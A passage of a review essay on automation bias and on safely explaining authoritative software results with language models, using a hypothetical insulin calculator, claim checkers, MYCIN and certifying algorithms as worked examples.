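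In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions only in the largest mazes. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves. The estimated effect in the largest mazes was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, which doesn't translate directly into percentage points. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than a bare suggestion, because they took so much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people tried that version.

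Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In another of their experiments, with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

The next table compares the written explanations. Its measures differ slightly between experiments, so the rows are best read across.

| Experiment and explanation | Correct advice accepted: without → with explanation | Wrong advice rejected or corrected: without → with explanation |
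|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, text | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 81–90% → 91–94% | 69–75% → 70% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument in favour | 61% → 75% | 47% → 42% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments on both sides | 61% → 68% | 47% → 53% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, language-model rationale | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

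Explanations consistently made people accept more correct advice. The results on wrong advice make sense if an explanation helps only when it exposes the error in something people can check with less effort than doing the task themselves. People can easily see that a path goes through a wall, and they can check a faulty step in an LSAT answer against the facts in the question. But a radiologist who doubts GPT-4's reasoning has to read the scan again, which is the whole task. A citation is easy to check, but it may confirm only that the answer matches the source, not that it suits the patient.

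The explanation must also be faithful. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that the explanation for a wrong maze solution always showed a path going through a wall. A language model could describe the same path in plausible prose without mentioning the wall.

For the painkiller pump, the message "limited because of kidney function" gives the nurse little to check. "Calculated for 90 kg" would let a nurse standing beside a 60 kg patient notice the typing error. Neither message would reveal that the software used the wrong dose per kilogram unless the nurse already knew the right one.

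### Intensive care summaries before language models

Researchers were comparing computer-written text with raw data well before language models. In the BabyTalk project, software called BT-45 summarised about 45 minutes of a premature or sick baby's heart rate, oxygen, temperature and other readings. It used rules to find patterns, choose the important ones and describe them in sentences. In an earlier experiment, 40 staff chose better actions from summaries written by human experts than from graphs, although most preferred the graphs. Some of those summaries took hours to write, so researchers had reason to automate them.

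*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, describes a test of the three formats with 35 doctors and nurses. Each person saw eight cases as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as BT-45 text, and had three minutes per case to choose from 18 actions. Their score was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. They scored 0.39 with human-written text, 0.34 with BT-45 text and 0.33 with graphs. The difference between BT-45 text and graphs was not significant.

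BT-45 did as well as the human writers for five of the eight main actions, but much worse for the other three:

| Main action needed | Human text | BT-45 text | What BT-45's text lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 | Signs that a sensor was faulty |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 | A joint description of core and skin temperature |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 | An overview of the whole period |

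The omission of sensor faults resembles the problem on Air France 447, where the computers detected bad data without clearly alerting the crew. In one case, BT-45 correctly classified an oxygen reading of 19 as a sensor error and left it out. Its text then reported that oxygen had "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and later "suddenly decreased to 9.3", which made no sense to readers who couldn't see the rise in between. Both statements were accurate, but a nurse could not have told from them that the sensor needed attention.

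A later system, BT-Nurse, generated partial shift summaries for two months in an Edinburgh intensive care unit. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* reports that nurses found 90% of them understandable, 70% accurate and 59% helpful. These ratings are opinions, and the preference for graphs in the earlier experiment shows that opinions can be a poor guide to performance.

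### The cost of reading in a cockpit

Automation bias is a concern in aviation too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Reading a longer explanation leaves a pilot less attention for flying.

In the experiment on persuasive explanations, response times became longer and more variable. The variation could matter more than the average in a system like TCAS, because a crew that reacts late loses separation even if other crews respond early.

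The medical trials can't establish how much information a cockpit aid should show. An experiment to find out would need pilots or controllers to use an aid that is sometimes wrong while other tasks compete for their attention. It should measure their workload and response time as well as how many of the aid's errors they catch.

### Rare errors and correct results

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong or biased in 20% to 50% of the cases. An assured computation should fail far less often, which changes the value of checking:

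average time saved by a check = chance that the answer is wrong × share of errors that the check reveals × time lost to a missed error

Suppose a missed error causes an hour of extra work and a check catches half the errors. If the answer is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves six minutes on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, a check saves less than two seconds. The check may still be worthwhile if an error could kill someone, but the person doing it will find an error only once in 2,000 checks. The Therac-25 operators learned to dismiss warnings after seeing far fewer than 2,000 harmless ones. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show this kind of learning, so they may overestimate how often people catch errors in routine use.

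Written cases could also make people look worse at catching errors than they are. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has more reason to be careful than someone completing an online survey. The effect of the 50-cent bonus in the maze tasks suggests that stakes matter.

These experiments also mostly test wrong answers, whereas a language model that explains an authoritative computation usually describes a correct one. Spitzer and colleagues provide some evidence about correct answers, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation. When the explanation used step-by-step reasoning, radiologists accepted the right diagnosis 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 90.8% if it was correct. In the other two formats, they accepted it 9 to 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was wrong, though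 the cases also differed.

A wrong explanation did little harm to the diagnosis in the step-by-step group. But the experiment did not test whether believing the explanation would have led the radiologists to make later mistakes, such as ordering the wrong follow-up scan.

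## A worked design: an insulin calculator whose answer is explained by a language model

People miss too many wrong explanations to be the only check on them, so a system that uses a language model has to catch most errors before anyone reads the text. A hypothetical insulin calculator shows how this could work. Its settings are illustrative and not medical advice.

### Seven units

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin at meals because food raises their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

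In the example, the user is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL, against a target of 100. One unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. One unit from an earlier injection is still active. The calculator works out:

dose = 60 ÷ 10 + (180 − 100) ÷ 40 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

It stores the result in a decision record:

| Field | Value |
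|---|---|
| Time | 12:30 |
| Carbohydrate | 60 g, typed by the user |
| Glucose and target | 180 and 100 mg/dL |
| Settings | 10 g per unit; 40 mg/dL per unit |
| Food dose | +6 units |
| Correction | +2 units; reason: glucose above target |
| Subtotal | 8 units |
| Active insulin | −1 unit; reason: 10:00 dose still working |
| Final dose | 7 units |
| Warnings | None |

A template turns this into "Take 7 units: 6 for 60 g of carbohydrate, plus 2 because your glucose is 180 and your target is 100, minus 1 still active from an earlier dose."

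A language model might write: "Your meal needs 6 units. Your glucose is above target, so 2 more will help bring it down. You still have 1 unit working from your 10:00 dose, which leaves 7."

The generated version is friendlier, but it leaves out the 60 g of carbohydrate and the glucose reading of 180, the two figures the user could check against the plate and the meter. Someone who had typed 60 instead of 40 would be more likely to notice the mistake when reading the template version.

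### From the record to the screen

Data flows only from the calculator to the language model, which can't change the record. This protects the dose only if the model supplies none of the calculator's inputs. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a language model reads a patient's notes, and fixed rules then apply a clinical guideline to the values it found. The same values always lead to the same decision, but a misread value can change it. If the insulin app let a model estimate the carbohydrate in "a bowl of pasta" and it estimated 80 g instead of 60, the calculator would correctly work out 9 units from a wrong number. Supplying that input would make the model part of the authoritative computation, so it would need the same assurance as the calculator.

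The calculator sends the large "7" directly to the screen, over the kind of separate data path that the Cambrian signallers lacked. If the model's explanation gives a different dose, the user at least sees the conflict.

The model receives only the record and a short instruction, so it can't mix in yesterday's glucose. Designers can restrict it further with a grammar, a set of rules about which words may come next. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language that combines grammars with templates to script a model's output. A grammar for the insulin app could rule out every number that isn't in the record, but it would still allow "take 2 units" because 2 is in the record. A grammar strict enough to put every number in its proper place would be close to a template.

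The model can still draw on its training. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received an altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

A checker therefore splits the finished text into claims and compares each one with the matching field in the record. Ordinary code can do the comparison exactly, but extracting claims from free prose is harder and usually takes another language model. As *Position* points out, a guarantee becomes probabilistic when the checker is a learned model. The two models might also misinterpret something in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure.

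Solatorio's protocol avoids part of this problem. The model must give each number a label identifying its source data. The program that draws the screen looks up that data and marks the number as verified only if it matches, so the model can't fake the mark. Designers choose how close the match must be, and Solatorio suggests exact equality for doses. Numbers that don't match or have no label can still appear without the mark. For an insulin app, rejecting the whole text when that happens would be safer.

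If any claim fails the check, or the model takes too long, the app displays the template. When the checker rejects a good explanation, the user loses only some friendlier wording, so the checker can be very strict. The designers should avoid retrying the model until a text passes, because every extra attempt increases the chance that an error the checker can't detect will reach the user.

### An error the checker catches and one it may miss

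Suppose the model writes: "Take 8 units: 6 for your meal and 2 because your glucose is high." It has ignored the active insulin.

| Claim | Field | Value in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 8 units | Final dose | 7 units | Mismatch |
| 6 units are for the meal | Food dose | 6 units | Match |
| 2 units are for high glucose | Correction | 2 units, glucose above target | Match |

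If the checker finds even one mismatch, the user sees the template. But it has to compare the 8 with the right field. A checker that only looked for each number somewhere in the record would accept this text, because 8 is the subtotal.

Now suppose the model writes, "Take 7 units. That includes 2 extra because your glucose is rising." The dose and the correction are right, and glucose is the reason for the correction, but the record contains a single reading and no trend data, so it doesn't support the claim that glucose is rising. A checker that reduces the second sentence to "correction, +2, glucose" would miss this error.

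The user might inject the correct 7 units but wrongly conclude that the calculator takes trends into account. Later, with a reading of 180 that is falling fast, they might assume that the calculator has already lowered the dose.

Checking the explanation for internal consistency wouldn't catch the false figures here. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes such a check for radiology reports, which uses logic to establish whether the diagnoses follow from the findings. That can expose bad reasoning, but "5 units for food, plus 3 for high glucose, minus 1 still active" correctly adds up to 7 even though two of its three figures are false.

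### What 2.5 wrong explanations a day would mean

Suppose the app generates 10,000 explanations a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and the checker catches 95% of the wrong ones:

wrong explanations displayed = 10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.95) = 2.5 a day

The 0.5% is optimistic compared with most measured error rates. Even so, it leaves one wrong explanation in 4,000, or about 900 a year. Someone who used the app three times a day would see one roughly every three and a half years. By the sampling rule given earlier, testers would need about 12,000 explanations in a row with no undetected error to support the one-in-4,000 rate with 95% confidence, and people would have to check each explanation carefully.

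These errors matter when they change what the user does. A user who reads that the calculator ignored the active insulin may subtract it a second time and inject 6 units. If one wrong explanation in 50 led to a wrong dose, there would be about 18 wrong doses a year. The makers would have to weigh those against the number of mistakes that good explanations prevent, and nobody can estimate that number without a trial.

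The average also doesn't show where the errors occur. With a reading of 60, the same formula gives (60 − 100) ÷ 40 = −1, so the correction subtracts one unit of insulin. A model trained mostly on examples where corrections add insulin could easily reverse this, much as models reversed surprising factors in credit decisions. An extra unit is most dangerous when glucose is already low. If a large share of the 2.5 errors occurred at low readings, the app would be much less safe than the total suggests.

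### MYCIN and the reconstructed reason

Explaining a decision from a record of its rules goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, applied hand-written rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first one, and so on up to the overall goal.

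Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept a program's advice if the program can explain its actions. That is a reason to build explanations, but the later experiments on wrong advice suggest that acceptance is a doubtful measure of success.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they replayed the rules the program had used, but they were less good at helping people understand. The developers were surprised by how little the explanations could accomplish when reused to teach students. For example, one rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. Students couldn't learn from a replay of the rule that the drug stains developing teeth, because the rule didn't contain that fact.

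Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, concluded that such traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than its users. They treated explanation as a separate problem, in which a second program reorganises the reasoning and adds knowledge the first did not need. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, took this further with a system that ignored the actual trace and reconstructed possible lines of reasoning for machining a part.

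The insulin app's designers face the same choice. Probably the most useful thing the app could tell a new user is "Insulin keeps working for hours, so a second full dose on top of the first could take your glucose too low." This is true, but a strict checker would reject it because it isn't in the decision record. The designers could add a small library of such statements, approved by a pharmacist and each tied to one rule. The model could then use this statement only when the calculator had subtracted active insulin.

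Kühn and Birk's approach is riskier for a medical device because it may explain an answer with a possible line of reasoning that the software didn't follow. An engineer looking for a bug would still need the trace.

### Answers that come with a proof

A *certifying algorithm* outputs an answer with a certificate, evidence that a simple program can use to check that the answer is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the problem of colouring a network's points in two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour.

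In a hospital, the task might be to split patients between two wards so that no two patients who could infect each other share one. An ordinary program answers yes or no to whether such a split exists, and the user has to trust it. If a certifying program answers yes, it also outputs the split, and the checker confirms that each risky pair is apart. If it answers no, it outputs a ring with an odd number of patients in which each could infect the next. The smallest such ring has three patients, and no split can work because two of them would have to share a ward.

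The checker doesn't depend on how the program found the ring, and the program may have many bugs that affect other inputs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) notes that the checker is "all the user has to trust", and that it is usually simple enough for engineers to prove correct mathematically. McConnell and colleagues add that the user should find it easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

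In *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, Bjørner, Heule and colleagues report on a June 2025 seminar about the state of certifying algorithms. The method has worked best for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. These programs have formally verified checkers, which can also catch errors caused by faulty hardware or a faulty compiler. In constraint programming, which covers tasks like scheduling, some researchers tried having the program write out reasons for its conclusions and trusting them. Bjørner and colleagues call this unsatisfactory because simple checkers can't efficiently verify such expressive reasons. A paragraph generated by a language model is much harder still for a simple checker to verify.

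The insulin record is a very simple certificate, since a second program can check it by redoing one line of arithmetic. It proves that 7 units follows from the inputs and settings, but not that the user is about to eat 60 g or that 10 g per unit is the right setting for this person.

A certificate, unlike a faithful explanation, doesn't have to describe how the program reached its answer. The ring of three patients is conclusive however the program found it. Where a certificate exists, it is better evidence that the answer is correct than any account of the program's reasoning. But there is no known certificate for "this is the best treatment for you", which is the sort of conclusion people most want explained.

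### What the published tests measured

The closest published match to the insulin design is in Klymenko (2026), *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. Conventional software monitors a sensor, such as a tank's level gauge. When the reading differs from the expected value, the software determines whether the cause is a change in the process, a failed instrument or data corrupted in transit, or it leaves the cause undetermined. A language model then puts that decision into words. Six rules check the text's format, length, stated cause, numbers and recommended next step, and whether it asserts any other cause. If the text fails any rule, the operator sees template text instead.

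Klymenko ran four small and medium-sized models on 260 simulated incidents. One model ran through two software frameworks, so the test produced 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed the rules, and the other four lacked a closing bracket. When Klymenko made the model server fail, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds every time.

Klymenko also rated 50 of the accepted explanations by hand and judged four unfaithful, including three that described growing noise in a sensor as a constant bias. Two others gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as how long a value had been stuck. Klymenko did not count these as unfaithful, although, like "take 8 units", they use a real number from the record in the wrong role.

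Four in 50 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%, and the only rater had built the system. At 8%, the insulin app would display 800 wrong explanations a day instead of 2.5. Larger commercial models would probably do better, but the test also gives reason to doubt that a checker catches 95% of errors. The models' instructions included the rules, and the models followed them, so the remaining errors were ones the rules didn't cover. A checker could therefore catch a much larger share of planted errors than of the errors that occur in use.

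The experiment supports leaving the decision to conventional software. When Klymenko gave the models the same evidence and asked them to name the cause themselves, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the software. But in the other 10%, the 26 incidents where the software was wrong, every explanation the gate accepted faithfully presented the wrong cause.

*SPL* (2026), which describes a similar pattern for mathematics, suggests that a smaller, faster model is enough once software has verified the result. Klymenko's smallest model made no unsupported claims in the rated sample, but eight of its ten explanations used none of the evidence and only restated what the cause meant, which a template could have done.

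Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, check for a wider range of errors by running the explanation backwards. One network turns a certificate about a financial compliance process into text, a second rebuilds the certificate from the text alone, and ordinary code compares the two:

soundness = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the rebuilt version

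completeness = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the original

In the insulin app, an explanation that omitted the 60 g would score low on completeness, but a checker that only examines the claims in a text can't detect omissions.

For 90.0% of the 420 test certificates, the version rebuilt from the explanation had no wrong facts, compared with 76.1% for the best pairing of general language models. The comparison favours the specialised network, which had up to 37 attempts at each certificate while the language models had one. With a single setting, it scored 61.7%. Using the same reconstruction to help choose each explanation and then to score it could also inflate the result. However, the second network makes mistakes on about 3.6% of correct texts, so Rodriguez and colleagues regard 90.0% as a lower bound. Of the 42 failures, 20 put a correctly copied name in the wrong role.

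Evaluations of other systems with this design have tested the decision more than the wording. *SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to rank possible diagnoses and can have a language model explain the ranking. In 37 of 42 written cases in child neurology, the specialists' consensus diagnosis was among the top five. That figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were right. In *LLM-COGNICA*, Koumi and Kakas (2026) have a logic program fill in a template such as "Option 1 holds because of Reason 1", which a language model paraphrases. They expect the paraphrase to be easy and accurate, but they evaluated a different step, the translation of written policies into rules.

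In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), the language model instead proposes the insulin dose and gives a reason, and fixed code limits the dose before the pump delivers it. In simulated adults, the better of two models kept glucose in the desired range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a standard dosing method that also received meal information. But the model's rate of catastrophic highs and lows was 1.60%, compared with 0.35% for the standard method.

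Sarkar sensibly doesn't count the explanation as evidence of safety. If the fixed code cuts a proposed 9 units to 7, the model's explanation was written to justify 9. If the model proposes 7 units when 5 would be right, the code may pass the dose because it is within the limits, along with a fluent argument for the wrong amount.

### Three positions

Some engineers would allow only fixed text and templates, which suit the insulin calculator well. The correction can add insulin, subtract it or be zero, there may or may not be active insulin, and the dose may or may not reach a safety limit. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sentence patterns, few enough to review and test in full. Translating them into 20 languages would take 240 sentences. Once these have been reviewed and tested, the wording has no error rate to estimate, and it doesn't change when a supplier releases a new model.

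The case for checked generated text is strongest where nobody can list the patterns in advance. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that someone must write new templates for every new kind of certificate, and a sensor fault or an alarm flood can take many more forms than a meal dose. Users also ask questions such as "Why is it less than yesterday?", which takes two records and a comparison to answer, and a menu of fixed answers would soon frustrate them. If the model fails, the user still gets an explanation from the template, and the checker enforces the same properties when the model is changed. How much the checker helps depends on whether those properties rule out the errors that hurt people, and Klymenko's results suggest that designers will find this out only by having people read a large sample of accepted texts.

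The third position is to choose a computation simple enough to need no separate explainer. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. Simple models are also often about as accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as age or a test result. One model Rudin uses as an example predicts rearrest from three short rules about age, sex and past offences, and does about as well as a proprietary tool used in American courts.

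Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations of learned models, such as the scores behind the credit decisions. It is weaker against restatements of a complete decision record, because a restatement can in principle be exact. It also doesn't apply where no simple model performs well enough. Sarkar notes that a decision tree that matched a learned insulin controller could need thousands of nodes, and people could verify a tree that large but not understand it.

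For the insulin calculator, templates and Rudin's approach lead to nearly the same screen, which shows the formula with the user's numbers filled in. A language model would be hard to justify for that screen. It might be worth adding for follow-up questions, and the app's developers should test it mainly on questions that the record can't answer, such as whether to inject less before a run. The checker has nothing to compare those answers with, so the app needs a fixed reply saying that it doesn't know.
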